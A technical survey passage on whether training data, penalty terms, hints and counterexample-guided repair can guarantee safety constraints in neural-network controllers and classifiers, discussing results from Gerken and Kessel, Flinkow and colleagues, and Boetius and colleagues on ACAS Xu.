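Some bounds still hold without convexity. Suppose the developer finds, after training, that training on just k of the N samples would have produced the same controller. If the controller also obeys the limit at the other N − k samples, these count as tests it has passed. The bound must allow for every way in which the k samples could have been chosen, which weakens it. With 5,000 samples and a one-in-a-million risk that the bound is wrong, the bound on the violation rate is about 1.8 percent for k = 10 and 31 percent for k = 500. The developer learns k only after training, and for a network there may be no small k.

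Another bound comes from counting the possible networks. With 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each, there are at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ of them. If the trained network obeys the limit at about 2.2 million random samples, its violation rate is at most 1 percent, with the same one-in-a-million risk of error. The simple rule for convex problems would require about 200,000 samples for 1,000 parameters. Testing a finished controller supports the same claim with only about 1,400 fresh samples. Adding random examples to a network's training is therefore an inefficient way to obtain a statistical guarantee, though it may still improve the network.

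### Where averaging restores the guarantee

In one case, training on finitely many examples does make a symmetry hint hold on every input. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, studied the average output of many networks that differ only in their random starting parameters. Suppose the right answer doesn't change when someone rotates an image by 90 degrees, and the training data contain all four rotated copies of every image. Gerken and Kessel prove that the average over infinitely many infinitely wide networks then gives the same output for all four rotations of any image, even one unlike anything in the data. This holds at every stage of training. The individual networks generally don't give the same output for all four rotations.

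The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, which makes training simple enough to solve exactly. The average network's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend on how similar the new image is to each training image. Rotating the new image and a training image together leaves their similarity unchanged. Rotating only the new image therefore exchanges the weights among the rotated copies of each training image, and since these copies share a label, the sum stays the same.

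*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that the width doesn't matter. The reason is a symmetry in the starting weights. Suppose the right answer is the same for x and −x, and each network has the form g(x) = c·ReLU(wx). Replacing w with −w gives a mirror-image network, whose output at x is g(−x). If w and −w are equally likely starting weights, each network is as likely as its mirror image. If the data also contain the mirrored copy of every example, the two networks remain mirror images after each training step. Their average is (g(x) + g(−x))/2, which is the same at x and −x for every x. The theorem requires a symmetric distribution of starting parameters and an architecture that doesn't itself favor one orientation. It also covers continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, and training on random batches.

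*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that, at infinite width, an ensemble of networks trained on data augmented for a symmetry converges to an ensemble of networks that have that symmetry built into their structure and are trained without augmentation.

The guarantee covers only the exact average, and a developer can train only finitely many networks. In one of Gerken and Kessel's experiments, networks predicted the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, an energy that stays the same when the grid is rotated. On inputs far from the training data, individual networks' predictions varied across the four rotations by 82 percent of a typical energy, while the average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by about 0.8 percent. In another experiment, networks trained on pictures of clothing classified handwritten digits. Without averaging, networks gave about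 20 percent of the rotated digits a different answer from the upright one, and an ensemble of 100 reduced this to about 5 percent.

Halving the remaining error takes four times as many networks. If the outputs of very wide networks for some image have a standard deviation of 0.1, by Gerken and Kessel's bound it takes about 800 networks to bring their average within 0.01 of the exact average with 99 percent probability, and that probability applies only to the one image.

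The argument also doesn't extend to a speed limit. Averaging cancels violations of a symmetry because opposite deviations are equally likely, but every violation of a speed limit is above the limit, so there is nothing to cancel it. Suppose each controller in a large ensemble follows the line 0.1 + x and has a spike of height 1 and width 0.05 at a random place in the region. In most of the region, the spikes raise the average speed by 0.125, so the average controller breaks the limit at every distance from 0.075 to 0.2, which is more than half of the region. It exceeds the limit by at most about 0.1, much less than a single controller does.

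### Are trained networks smoother than this?

Controllers trained in practice may not have a spike like this. The examples in this argument are constructions, and the theorem about PINNs shows only that bad solutions exist. Training usually starts from small random parameters and changes them step by step, and developers often add ridge regularization, so there is no particular reason for a spike to appear if it doesn't reduce the loss. The proofs for the aircraft networks partly support this view, because they show that ordinary training produced networks that obeyed several safety constraints on entire regions.

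The objection is strongest for models with few inputs, where a violation between closely spaced examples has to be steep. With many inputs, the examples are usually far enough apart that a violation can be gradual. Suppose the region is a box with 30 inputs, each from 0 to 1, and the developer places a billion examples in it at random. At least half of the region is more than 0.7 away from every example. A cone-shaped bump of height 1 fits there with a slope of about 1.4, only a little steeper than the line 0.1 + x. So even a fairly smooth network can break the constraint far from its examples.

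Many small slopes can also add up. If a network's output changes by only 0.01 per unit of brightness in each of an image's 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction changes the output by about 0.78. Katz and colleagues say they built their verifier partly because trained networks had been observed to react wrongly to slight changes in their inputs.

Gerken and Kessel's individual networks were trained in the ordinary way, not designed to fail, yet they broke the symmetry badly on unfamiliar inputs even though their training data contained every rotation of every example. In the magnetic experiment, those inputs were extreme, with typical spin values around 20 where the real ones are 1 or −1. The result is therefore stronger evidence about inputs outside the range of the data than about gaps between examples. But a constraint region often includes inputs outside that range,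 because developers write safety constraints partly for situations that the data rarely contain.

The aircraft networks are mixed evidence too. Boetius and colleagues collected 34 repair cases from this family, so some of the networks did not meet their specifications after ordinary training.

Smoothness helps the developer prove the speed limit only if there is a proven bound on the controller's slope. If the controller's speed is at most 0.25 at examples spaced 0.05 apart, and its slope provably never exceeds 2, the speed can't rise above 0.3 between them. The spiked controller has a slope of 41 on its way up, and no check at the five examples would reveal this steepness.

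## How far do added examples and penalties reduce violations in practice?

In experiments, added examples and penalty terms usually make violations rare on randomly chosen inputs. But when researchers search the same networks for violations, they still find them near roughly 2 to 40 percent of their starting inputs. Accuracy falls by anywhere from zero to about 15 percentage points, depending largely on whether the data agree with the safety rule.

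### Keeping a simulated car on the track

Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, taught networks to steer a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. They recorded a simple programmed driver on ten tracks and trained a network to predict the driver's steering from the camera image and sensor readings. The rule was that a car near one edge of the track must head toward the other. One part of the network learned from the recordings and another learned the rule. The parts shared some layers, and a weight determined how much the rule counted.

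Ghosh and colleagues measured violations with a danger score, which adds up the angles by which the car heads the wrong way near an edge. Ten errors of 1 degree count as much as one error of 10 degrees, so the score doesn't give a violation rate. On recordings of a driver with fixed habits, raising the weight lowered both the steering error and the danger score, until the weight became too high and training got worse. On more varied recordings, the steering was harder to predict, but the network learned the rule better, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to the wider range of positions on the track. Their rule affects training only at inputs that meet its condition, so the network can't learn it from a driver who never strays near the edge.

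They also suggest setting a very high weight when a rule needs strict enforcement, even though they found that too high a weight made training worse.

A smaller test used training data that sometimes break the rule. A car is at one of ten positions on a two-lane road with an obstacle ahead. The recorded driver takes the correct action 80 percent of the time and each of the two wrong ones 10 percent of the time. The rule forbids turning left from the left lane or right from the right lane, since either takes the car off the road. Trained without the rule, a network with five hidden neurons gave the forbidden left turn at the starting position a probability of about 0.1, matching the driver's. With a penalty of weight 1, the probability fell to 0.0093.

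If the car picks its actions at random with these probabilities, it still has a 61 percent chance of leaving the road at least once in 100 starts. A car that always takes the most probable action would avoid this turn with or without the penalty. Ghosh and colleagues note that a higher weight would lower the probability further. But it can't reach zero, because the last step of their network gives every action a probability above zero.

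### Where to check monotonicity

A monotonicity penalty compares the outputs at pairs of inputs, so the developer must choose where to place the pairs. Sill and Abu-Mostafa drew theirs from a bell curve fitted to the data. If there is only one input variable, a regular grid is enough to cover the whole range.

*GC-ART* (2026) uses such a grid for an image classifier that first adjusts brightness with a learned curve. If the curve falls anywhere, some lighter areas come out darker than areas that started darker, and the classifier may lose information it needs. The penalty adds up the drops between neighboring points on a grid of 32 brightness levels. The developers chose the grid size and the penalty weight of 10 by hand, and they state that the penalty doesn't guarantee monotonicity. A dip that begins and ends between two neighboring levels adds nothing to the penalty. The curve is "second-order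 rational", which usually means a ratio of two quadratic polynomials. Such a curve changes direction at most twice, and the quadratic formula gives the places where it does, so a developer could check after training whether the curve ever falls.

Grids quickly become too large as the number of inputs grows. Six inputs with 32 levels each give about a billion points. *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026) instead applies the penalty at generated points, for instance in the smallest box that contains the training inputs. ("Monotone" there describes a game between several decision-makers, not an output that rises with an input.) These points don't need measured outputs, so they are virtual examples in Abu-Mostafa's sense. The box also contains combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, which is an advantage for a safety constraint.

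The developer must also choose the penalty weight. *DIM* (2025) tested six weights between 0 and 1, measuring the error on held-out data and the share of neighboring predictions that follow the expected trend. It then picked the weight with the lowest error that didn't significantly reduce compliance. On monotonic artificial data, the penalty didn't worsen accuracy. Choosing the weight this way makes sense when monotonicity is a hint meant to improve predictions. For a safety constraint, the developer would first set an acceptable violation rate and then look for the most accurate model that meets it.

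### Invariance on generated images

Random points make poor virtual examples for images, because a random grid of pixels looks like static, and a network that behaves well on static may not behave well on photographs. *Generative Hints* (Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu, 2025) therefore used a generative model to produce the virtual examples.

For each data set, they trained an image generator, StyleGAN3, on the training photographs. While the classifier trained, the generator supplied one unlabeled artificial image for every real one. The classifier processed each artificial image twice, once unchanged and once after a change that shouldn't affect its answer. One set of runs used small rotations, shifts and mirror images, another raised or lowered brightness, contrast and color saturation by up to 20 percent, and a third used cropping. The hint loss grew with the difference between the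 classifier's two answers. Training alternated between a batch of real images and a batch of artificial ones, a simple schedule that Abu-Mostafa had described in 1993.

The baseline applied the same changes to the real images as ordinary augmentation, so the comparison shows what the explicit hint adds. (The match isn't perfect, because the baseline mirrored half of the real images while the corresponding hint runs mirrored all of them.) These are the results for ViT-B, a standard image-recognition network, averaged over the three kinds of change and five runs of each:

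| Data set | Accuracy, augmentation only | Accuracy, with hints | Hint loss, augmentation only | Hint loss, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 90.15% | 90.77% | 0.714 | 0.000044 |
| Aircraft | 83.77% | 85.09% | 0.722 | 0.00000018 |
| Birds | 88.09% | 88.75% | 0.571 | 0.000044 |
| Flowers | 98.99% | 99.46% | 0.196 | 0.00085 |

For a network that chooses between two classes, a hint loss of 0.71 corresponds to giving a class 78 percent probability before the change and 22 percent after it. Augmentation alone therefore left the networks quite inconsistent, even on images that closely resemble the training data. A loss of 0.000044 corresponds to a shift of about half a percentage point around 50 percent. But the hint loss is an average, so 0.000044 would also fit a network that swings from 78 to 22 percent on one image in 16,000 and doesn't change its answer on the others.

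Dimnaku and colleagues measured the hint loss in this table on artificial images from the generator they had used in training. A network that can tell artificial images from real ones could, in principle, bring this loss to zero by giving every artificial image the same answer, and its accuracy on real photographs wouldn't reveal this. In another experiment, they compared the hint loss on artificial chest X-rays with the loss on real training X-rays at 120 points during training. The two losses had a correlation of 0.91 with a good generator and were unrelated with a poor one. The correlation makes it unlikely that the network was treating artificial images differently, but it doesn't show that the loss was as low on real images as on artificial ones.

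The quality of the generator also affected accuracy. A common measure of this quality is the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the artificial images more closely resemble real ones. In a test of the brightness hint on the car photographs, using a different network, augmentation alone gave 91.11 percent accuracy. Adding hints raised this to 92.13 percent when the generator's distance was 5.3, but lowered it slightly to 91.09 percent when the distance was 31.

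Choosing a hint requires knowledge of the field. For the X-rays, Dimnaku and colleagues used only small shifts and rotations, because brightness can carry medical information and cropping can remove the part that matters. The hint reduced the squared error by 1.3 percent on average, improving results for seven of the nine findings and slightly worsening them for the other two.

All of this concerns images like those in the training set, which the generator learned to imitate. Unfamiliar inputs are harder, as Gerken and Kessel found when they tested networks trained on rotated pictures of clothing by having them classify handwritten digits. A generator that had seen only clothing would not have produced digits to train on.

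### Logical rules on training images and beyond

Thomas Flinkow and colleagues have tested penalties derived from logical rules in three rounds of experiments. They compared DL2, Fischer and colleagues' method for translating rules into penalties, with several fuzzy logics, which give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

In the first round, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, applied the rules only at the training images. One set of rules for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, was based on which classes resemble each other. For example, if the network rates an image as plausibly a car, it must rate "truck" at least as high as "dog". They used only half of the training data and made 10 percent of the labels wrong, to leave room for the rules to improve the network. Without a penalty, the network satisfied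 the rules on 48.7 percent of images. A penalty based on the best fuzzy logic raised this to 90.7 percent, while accuracy fell only from 79.1 to 78.3 percent. With a penalty based on DL2, the figure was only 52.2 percent.

Two of the fuzzy logics lowered the network's compliance with the rules on pictures of clothing, from 84 percent of images to about 80, and also lowered its accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that the penalty weight distorted many of their comparisons. They tried 15 weights for each logic, and compliance rose and fell irregularly as the weight increased, so the result at one weight was a poor guide to the result at the next.

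Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan concluded that the rules had made little difference in their earlier experiments because the training images didn't contain enough violations to learn from. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (2024), they therefore searched for a violation near each training image and applied the penalty there. The search starts from a nearby point and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that makes the violation worse. They also let an algorithm adjust the penalty weight during training.

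For the handwritten digits of MNIST and for the clothing, the rule was that noise on the pixels must not change the probability of any class by more than 0.1. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the noise could change each pixel by up to 0.4 for the digits and 0.2 for the clothing. For traffic signs, the rule was that under slight noise the network must give each group of similar signs, such as all speed limits, a total probability of either at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. The table shows violation rates on test images, first with random noise and then with noise from a search:

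| Task | Training | Accuracy | Violations, random noise | Violations, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No penalty | 99.17% | 20.59% | 99.98% |
| | DL2 | 92.97% | 0.56% | 19.18% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 91.02% | 0.00% | 6.53% |
| Clothing | No penalty | 89.79% | 44.19% | 99.98% |
| | DL2 | 79.22% | 0.34% | 41.86% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 75.23% | 0.45% | 13.11% |
| Traffic signs | No penalty | 98.66% | 3.36% | 36.39% |
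| | DL2 | 98.27% | 1.23% | 11.39% |
| | Best fuzzy logic | 98.05% | 1.05% | 5.79% |

The rule for digits and clothing is a single comparison, so the two losses differ only in how they measure an overshoot. DL2 uses the overshoot itself, while the fuzzy loss divides it by the sum of the two numbers compared. If the probability changes by c, the fuzzy loss is (c − 0.1)/(c + 0.1), and its slope is about 30 times as steep just above the limit of 0.1 as at c = 1. The fuzzy loss therefore pushes hardest on small violations, which may be why it removed more of them and reduced accuracy more.

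### A drone that should glide along a line

The third round is closer to the vehicle controller. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, trained a small network to steer a gliding drone whose design imitates a winged seed. The network receives six measurements, such as speed and pitch angle, and outputs the position of the drone's center of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. A higher value makes the drone pitch down. They again trained on violations found by search, this time within boxes of allowed measurements instead of small neighborhoods of images. These are the results for DL2, with the controller's typical error shown as a multiple of the plain network's:

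| Rule | Plain network, violations (random / search) | With DL2, violations (random / search) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: output at least 0.187 | 3.1% / 65.6% | 0% / 1.6% | 1.8× |
| Near the line at a suitable angle: output from 0.184 to 0.19 | 76.6% / 100% | 0% / 4.7% | 2.9× |
| Just above the line, diving fast: output at most 0.187 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 4.7% | 3.4× |
| Near the line: output changes only gradually | 42.2% / 100% | 0% / 28.1% | 5.1× |

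For the last rule, training with a fuzzy logic reduced the violation rate under search to 6.3 percent, but the error rose to six times that of the plain network. Flinkow and colleagues trained 11 controllers with various logics. None broke its rule on a random input, but a search found violations in all 11. The researchers conclude that such methods provide almost no formal guarantees.

### What zero violations in a test means

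If a model completes n independent tests without a violation, its violation rate on the distribution tested is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 10,000 tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a violation.

Under random noise, the network with the fuzzy loss broke the rule on none of the 10,000 images in the standard MNIST test set, but the search found violations near 653 of them (6.53 percent). The results are compatible because the 3/n bound limits how often random noise causes a violation, not how many images have a violation nearby. The two can be very different in 784 dimensions. If a network's output depended equally on all 784 pixels of a digit, noise in the worst direction would change the output about 48 times as much as typical random noise of the same range.

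Which of the two numbers matters depends on where the inputs come from. For dust on a camera lens, the figure from random inputs may be close to the truth. If an attacker chooses the noise, the figure from searching for violations is more relevant, but even that is only a lower bound if the search can miss some.

The rule also requires enough independent tests. All the percentages for the drone are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the researchers tested about 64 inputs per rule. If so, finding zero violations on random inputs only shows that the violation rate is below about 4.6 percent. Repeated tests on the same few images also provide less evidence than the same number of tests on different images. Suppose a tester applies 100 random noise patterns to each of 100 images, and the network violates a safety rule on every noisy version of 1 percent of all images. The chance that all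 10,000 tests find no violations is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent.

The 3/n bound also holds only if the developer did not use the tests to choose the network. In the experiments on digits, Flinkow and colleagues report the best result from the last tenth of training, as judged on the test images. If that means the best of five versions of the network, a bound that covers all five is about 4.6/n, or 0.046 percent for 10,000 tests. This correction is small, but it grows with the number of networks and penalty weights a developer tries.

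### What the accuracy pays for

The penalty did not reduce performance when the rule described the data well. In TORCS, the programmed driver already steered safely, and in the car photographs, a slightly darker image still showed the same model of car. Every weight tested for the brightness hint, from 1 to 100, gave higher accuracy on the car photographs than augmentation alone. The hint was largely true, so training could enforce it strongly without losing correct answers.

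The noise rule for digits and clothing can conflict with the labels. If two digit images differ by at most 0.8 at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within 0.4 of both. The rule requires the network's probabilities for each of the two images to be within 0.1 of those for the halfway image, so they can differ from each other by at most 0.2. If one image is a 4 and the other a 9, the network can't be confident and correct about both. Some of the lost accuracy is therefore due to the rule itself, and no better training method could recover it.

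A network can also obey a rule in a way the developer didn't intend. A drone controller that always outputs 0.187 would satisfy all four rules above, but it would never steer. The trained controllers may have higher error partly because they moved toward this kind of solution.

A network can also satisfy a rule of the form "if A, then B" by making A false. Flinkow and colleagues tested a pair of such rules on the digits. The first says that if the network gives the even digits a high total probability, the incorrect even digits must together still have a higher probability than the odd digits. The second says the same with odd and even exchanged. About half of the digits are even, so the condition of each rule should be false about half of the time. After training with one of the fuzzy logics, both conditions were false about 95 percent of the time, so the network rarely gave either group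 a high total probability. With four other logics, the condition of one rule was true for every input and the condition of the other was true for none.

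## Does searching for violations and training on them close the gap?

Flinkow and colleagues trained 11 drone controllers on violations that a search had found, but a further search still found violations in all of them. A developer can repeat the search after every round of training and finish with a search that can't miss a violation. If that last search finds none, the constraint holds on the whole region. But training may never produce a network that passes, and such a search is practical only for fairly small networks.

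The method is a loop:

1. Train the model on the data and on all the counterexamples found so far.
2. Search the constraint region for an input on which the model breaks the constraint.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Boetius and colleagues call this method counterexample-guided repair, and control engineers often call it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A tutorial for control engineers, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), describes it as a typical way to train a controller that must later be formally verified, because randomly sampled training points aren't enough.

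In the spiked vehicle controller, a search of the region can find the peak at distance 0.125. The developer adds that distance as a sixth example of the speed limit and retrains. If the new controller has a narrower spike, the next search can find a distance inside it. The added examples are therefore at points where the current controller fails, rather than on a grid the developer chose in advance.

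Developers can add a counterexample as a training example, a penalty or a strict condition. *SpecRepair* (2021) retrains the network with a penalty on the violations it finds. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) samples several points around each counterexample, so that the network learns to behave well nearby instead of memorizing a single point.

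### Falsifiers and verifiers

A falsifier is a fast search that may miss violations. A common kind, which Flinkow and colleagues used, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that makes the violation worse. Suppose it searches the spiked controller starting at distance 0.05. The speed rises with distance there, so the search moves right, reaches the spike at 0.10 and climbs to the peak. If it starts at 0.18, it still moves right, but it stops at the edge of the region, where the speed is exactly 0.3, and finds no violation.

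A verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists and otherwise proves that there is none. The problem is NP-complete, so this can take a very long time for a large network.

The guarantee comes from the verifier's final proof, whatever examples or penalties the developer used in training. A new network trained on the same counterexamples from a different random start may have a spike somewhere else, so it needs its own proof. A network trained without counterexamples is just as safe if the verifier passes it. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), for example, training may not converge, but any network that the verifier passes meets the conditions.

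For some constraints, developers have only falsifiers. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi and colleagues (2018) searched for mistakes in a car-detection network. They generated artificial road scenes and added the ones that the network got wrong to its training data. They also kept a table of the scene features that went with mistakes, such as the lighting or a car's position, and used it to choose further scenes. But the method could not prove that no mistakes remained, and it could find only mistakes that occur in scenes the generator can draw.

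### Adversarial training is the loop without the proof

Adversarial training applies the same loop to small changes in the input. For each training image, a falsifier changes the pixels within a set limit to make the network's error as large as possible. The network then trains on the changed image with the original label. The falsifier searches again after each training step because the network has changed. Training ends after a set number of passes or when the results stop improving, and no verifier checks the outcome.

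*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) calls networks trained on violations found by searching "empirically robust". A stronger attack may still find violations that the training missed. The paper also describes an arms race in which attackers broke defenses with attacks the designers hadn't considered.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the arms race as still going on. Adversarially trained image classifiers in 2025 and 2026 generally resist the kind of change they trained on much better than ordinary ones do, though they are usually somewhat less accurate. Attacks still succeed on a considerable share of images, and resistance to one kind of change doesn't ensure resistance to another.

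### Does the loop always end?

Boetius and colleagues prove that when a loop with a verifier ends, the final model satisfies the constraint and is the best model that does, provided each round of training finds the best model for the conditions collected so far. Those conditions are only part of the full constraint, so any model that satisfies the full constraint also satisfies them and cannot do better. If training finds only a local optimum, the final model is a local optimum too.

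They also prove that the loop ends for linear models if the region has flat sides and the verifier always returns the worst violation. That violation is at one of the region's finitely many corners. Each new model obeys the constraint at every corner the verifier has returned, so the verifier can't return the same one twice. For a straight-line vehicle controller, the loop ends after at most two counterexamples. The same argument works for a single artificial neuron on a box, as long as the verifier picks a corner when several inputs are equally bad.

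The loop can run forever if the verifier returns an arbitrary violation, even in a simple linear model. Boetius and colleagues give the example f(x) = t − x, where t is the only parameter and the output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. t must therefore be at least 1, but training picks the smallest t that the examples allow.

Training starts with t = 0. Suppose the verifier first returns x = 1/6, where the output is −1/6, and training raises t to 1/6. The verifier then returns x = 1/4, and training raises t to 1/4. The next counterexamples are 3/10 and 1/3, and the nth is 1/2 − 1/(n + 2). Each one is a real violation, but t never reaches 1/2, so the output at x = 1 stays below −1/2. A verifier that looks for the worst violation returns x = 1 in the first round. Training then sets t to 1, and the loop ends.

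A small safety margin also solves the problem. If training requires an output of at least 0.01 at every counterexample, t rises by more than 0.01 each round, because each counterexample is larger than the current t. The loop then ends within 100 rounds, no matter which violations the verifier returns.

For networks, returning the worst violation isn't always enough. Boetius and colleagues prove this for unbounded input regions, using a model that outputs ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(−t). The output must be at least 1 for every number x, and training minimizes ReLU(−t), which is smallest when t is zero or positive. At t = 0, the output is 0 for every positive x, so all of these violations are equally bad. If the verifier returns x = 3, training can raise t to 4, which gives an output of 1 there but still 0 from x = 4 onward. If the verifier then returns x = 10, t rises to 11, and this can continue forever.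 Each round moves t further from the best solution, t = −1, where the output is at least 1 everywhere.

Most real inputs have limits. If x couldn't exceed 100 in this example, t = 101 would satisfy the constraint. For networks with bounded input regions, Boetius and colleagues could neither prove that the loop always ends nor find a case where it doesn't.

The question still appears to be open. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, repeat that the loop isn't generally guaranteed to end. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, cite the 2023 paper when they say that repairing a network by further training loses any guarantee of ending. Developers therefore often set a limit in advance. For example, the loop in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety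 Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) stops when a network passes or time runs out.

A developer can guarantee that the loop ends by combining a margin with a limit on the network's slope. Suppose training requires a speed of at most 0.29 at every counterexample, and the controller's slope can never exceed 41. Then no later controller can exceed the speed limit of 0.3 within 0.01/41, or about 0.00024, of an earlier counterexample. The region from 0 to 0.2 has room for about 820 points at that spacing, so the loop ends within about 820 rounds. The loop may still end in failure, because training may not find a controller that meets all the conditions. The maximum number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

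### Repairing the aircraft networks

The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 belong to a system called ACAS Xu. Its developers computed a table of the best maneuvers, which took up about 2 gigabytes. They then trained 45 networks to imitate the table, which reduced the storage needed to about 2 megabytes. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and handles a different class of encounter. It receives five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five actions: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means staying on course. The system advises the action with the lowest score.

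One safety rule applies when the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,948 feet (about 17 kilometers) away. In that case, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, which would make it the least recommended action. This is a weak requirement, since the network may still advise a turn, but 34 of the 45 networks violated it after ordinary training.

Boetius and colleagues repaired these 34 networks and three groups of other networks. They compared a verifier that stops at the first violation with one that always finds the worst:

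| Task | Parameters per network (about) | Repaired, first violation | Repaired, worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance | 13,000 | 100% | 82% |
| Handwritten digits | 65,000 | 100% | 96% |
| Collisions between particles | 200 | 90% | 90% |
| Database index | 300 | 92% | 92% |

On the two larger kinds of network, the verifier that stops early was usually faster than the one that finds the worst violation. The latter should have the advantage in theory, and it often needed fewer rounds, but each search took too long. Because each repair was limited to three hours, the verifier that stops early also repaired more of the larger networks. On the two small kinds, the choice of verifier rarely made much difference.

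Repairs failed either because time ran out or because training couldn't remove the violations already found, and none of the failures looked like an endless loop. Boetius and colleagues leave open why the loop ends in practice even with a verifier that stops early. Part of the reason may be that their training method requires the network to satisfy each condition by a margin of at least 0.0001.

A falsifier can save time if the developer calls the verifier only when the falsifier finds nothing more. On the digits, a falsifier that follows the slope was about ten times as fast as the verifier. Using it first gave the fastest repair in 70 percent of cases, while using only the verifier that stops early was fastest in 26 percent. On the aircraft networks, the same falsifier generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks had some. A developer who relied on it alone would have thought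 these networks were safe.

The repaired aircraft networks mostly gave the same advice as before. Boetius and colleagues compared each with its original on more than 24 million inputs, excluding those where the original broke the rule, and the median agreement was 99.6 percent. But after one repair that used a different falsifier, agreement was only 14.5 percent. The verifier, which checked only the one rule, had passed that network too.

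### Which networks can developers repair?

In theory, a developer could skip the loop and ask a solver directly for parameters that satisfy the constraint on every input. Cohen and Stricman did this with an SMT solver, starting from a trained network and changing only a few of its weights. This is harder than verification because the solver must search over many possible networks instead of checking one. Their method worked only for networks with up to a few hundred parameters.

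Another approach, a repair method called APRNN, keeps the network's ReLUs from switching on or off anywhere in a region. As in the earlier corner argument, it then only has to correct the output at the region's corners. But a box with 16 inputs has 65,536 corners, and Ma and colleagues report that APRNN needed more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory for a repair of that size.

Ma and colleagues' own method, ProRepair, searches for counterexamples instead of listing the corners. It adjusts the network's early layers to correct the counterexamples, then computes bounds on the output to check the result. If the bounds are too loose to prove the constraint, it splits the region into smaller boxes and repeats the process. On the aircraft rule, it repaired all 36 networks tested, in 1 to 21 seconds each, while APRNN repaired 8. Two of the 36 aren't among the 34 that Boetius and colleagues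 list as breaking the rule. The loop had already repaired all 34 in 2023, so ProRepair's main advantage over it is probably speed. Ma and colleagues don't report how much the networks' other advice changed, because the original training and test data aren't public.

Ma and colleagues also repaired much larger image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG, but only at individual images. Each classifier had a planted backdoor that made it misclassify images containing a hidden pattern. They gave ProRepair 50 images with the pattern, and it corrected the classifier's answers on all of them in about 1 to 2 seconds. The guarantee covers only those 50 images. Across 24 combinations of network, data set and attack, the repaired classifiers correctly classified 29 to 98 percent of other images with the same pattern.

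A repair can also leave the original weights unchanged. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* adds a small patch network that corrects the output on the linear piece containing the faulty input. Ma and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier, using 100 images for each of 15 kinds of distortion. It corrected all of them without reducing accuracy on ordinary images, but accuracy on other distorted images rose only from 75.3 to 75.4 percent on average. ProRepair raised it to 88.1 percent. Ma and colleagues compare the patches to a lookup table.

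Network size limits any method that ends in a proof. According to Ma and colleagues, solvers that always reach a definite answer can handle networks with hundreds of neurons. Programs that only compute bounds can handle about 100,000 neurons, but they sometimes fail to prove a constraint that holds.

The size of the region matters as well. Boetius and colleagues repaired digit classifiers, but the guarantee for each classifier covers only 25 training images, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. They call specifications of this size "not practically relevant" and say they chose them to make 50 repairs feasible.

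Some methods also use the proof during training. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) adds to the loss a provable bound on the worst violation, a technique called certified training. A counterexample search first helps remove most violations, so that later training can mainly make the network easier to verify.

Another option is to search for violations each time someone uses the model. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020) trains a network on violations of monotonicity, but its guarantee doesn't depend on this training. Suppose the vehicle's speed must never fall as the distance grows. For each distance, a solver finds the lowest speed the network sets at that distance or any larger one, and the vehicle uses this speed. The resulting speeds are monotone whatever the network has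 learned. In the spiked controller, this method lowers the speed at distance 0.125 from 1.225 to 0.25. But the vehicle must wait for the solver before every decision.

### When a violation comes several steps later

A speed limit applies to each output separately. But if the rule is that the vehicle must never hit an obstacle, the mistake may come several decisions before the collision, when the vehicle was going too fast to brake in time. A counterexample is then a starting situation from which the controller eventually causes a crash, and checking one requires simulating everything that follows.

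Boetius and Leue propose training a second network, a safety critic, to predict whether a situation will end badly. The controller then trains against the critic's prediction instead of a full simulation. The critic can be wrong, so each round must correct it too. They warn that if the critic trains only on the latest controller's crashes, it may forget the earlier ones, and the controller may return to its original behavior and restart the cycle. Keeping all the old crashes in the critic's training data prevents this, but they report no experiments.

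Kresse and colleagues prove that their repair method always ends, but only for controllers that divide the possible situations into finitely many cells and take the same action everywhere within a cell. When the verifier finds that a crash is possible, the method looks for a safer action in the cells just before the crash. If there is none, it goes back another step. The repair changes the action only in the cells it selects, so it can't introduce a spike elsewhere. The vehicle may then reach new situations, but the verifier checks those too. Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control. The method can also stop with the answer "unknown", in which case the developer has no safe controller.

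## What must be added to guarantee a constraint in a neural network?

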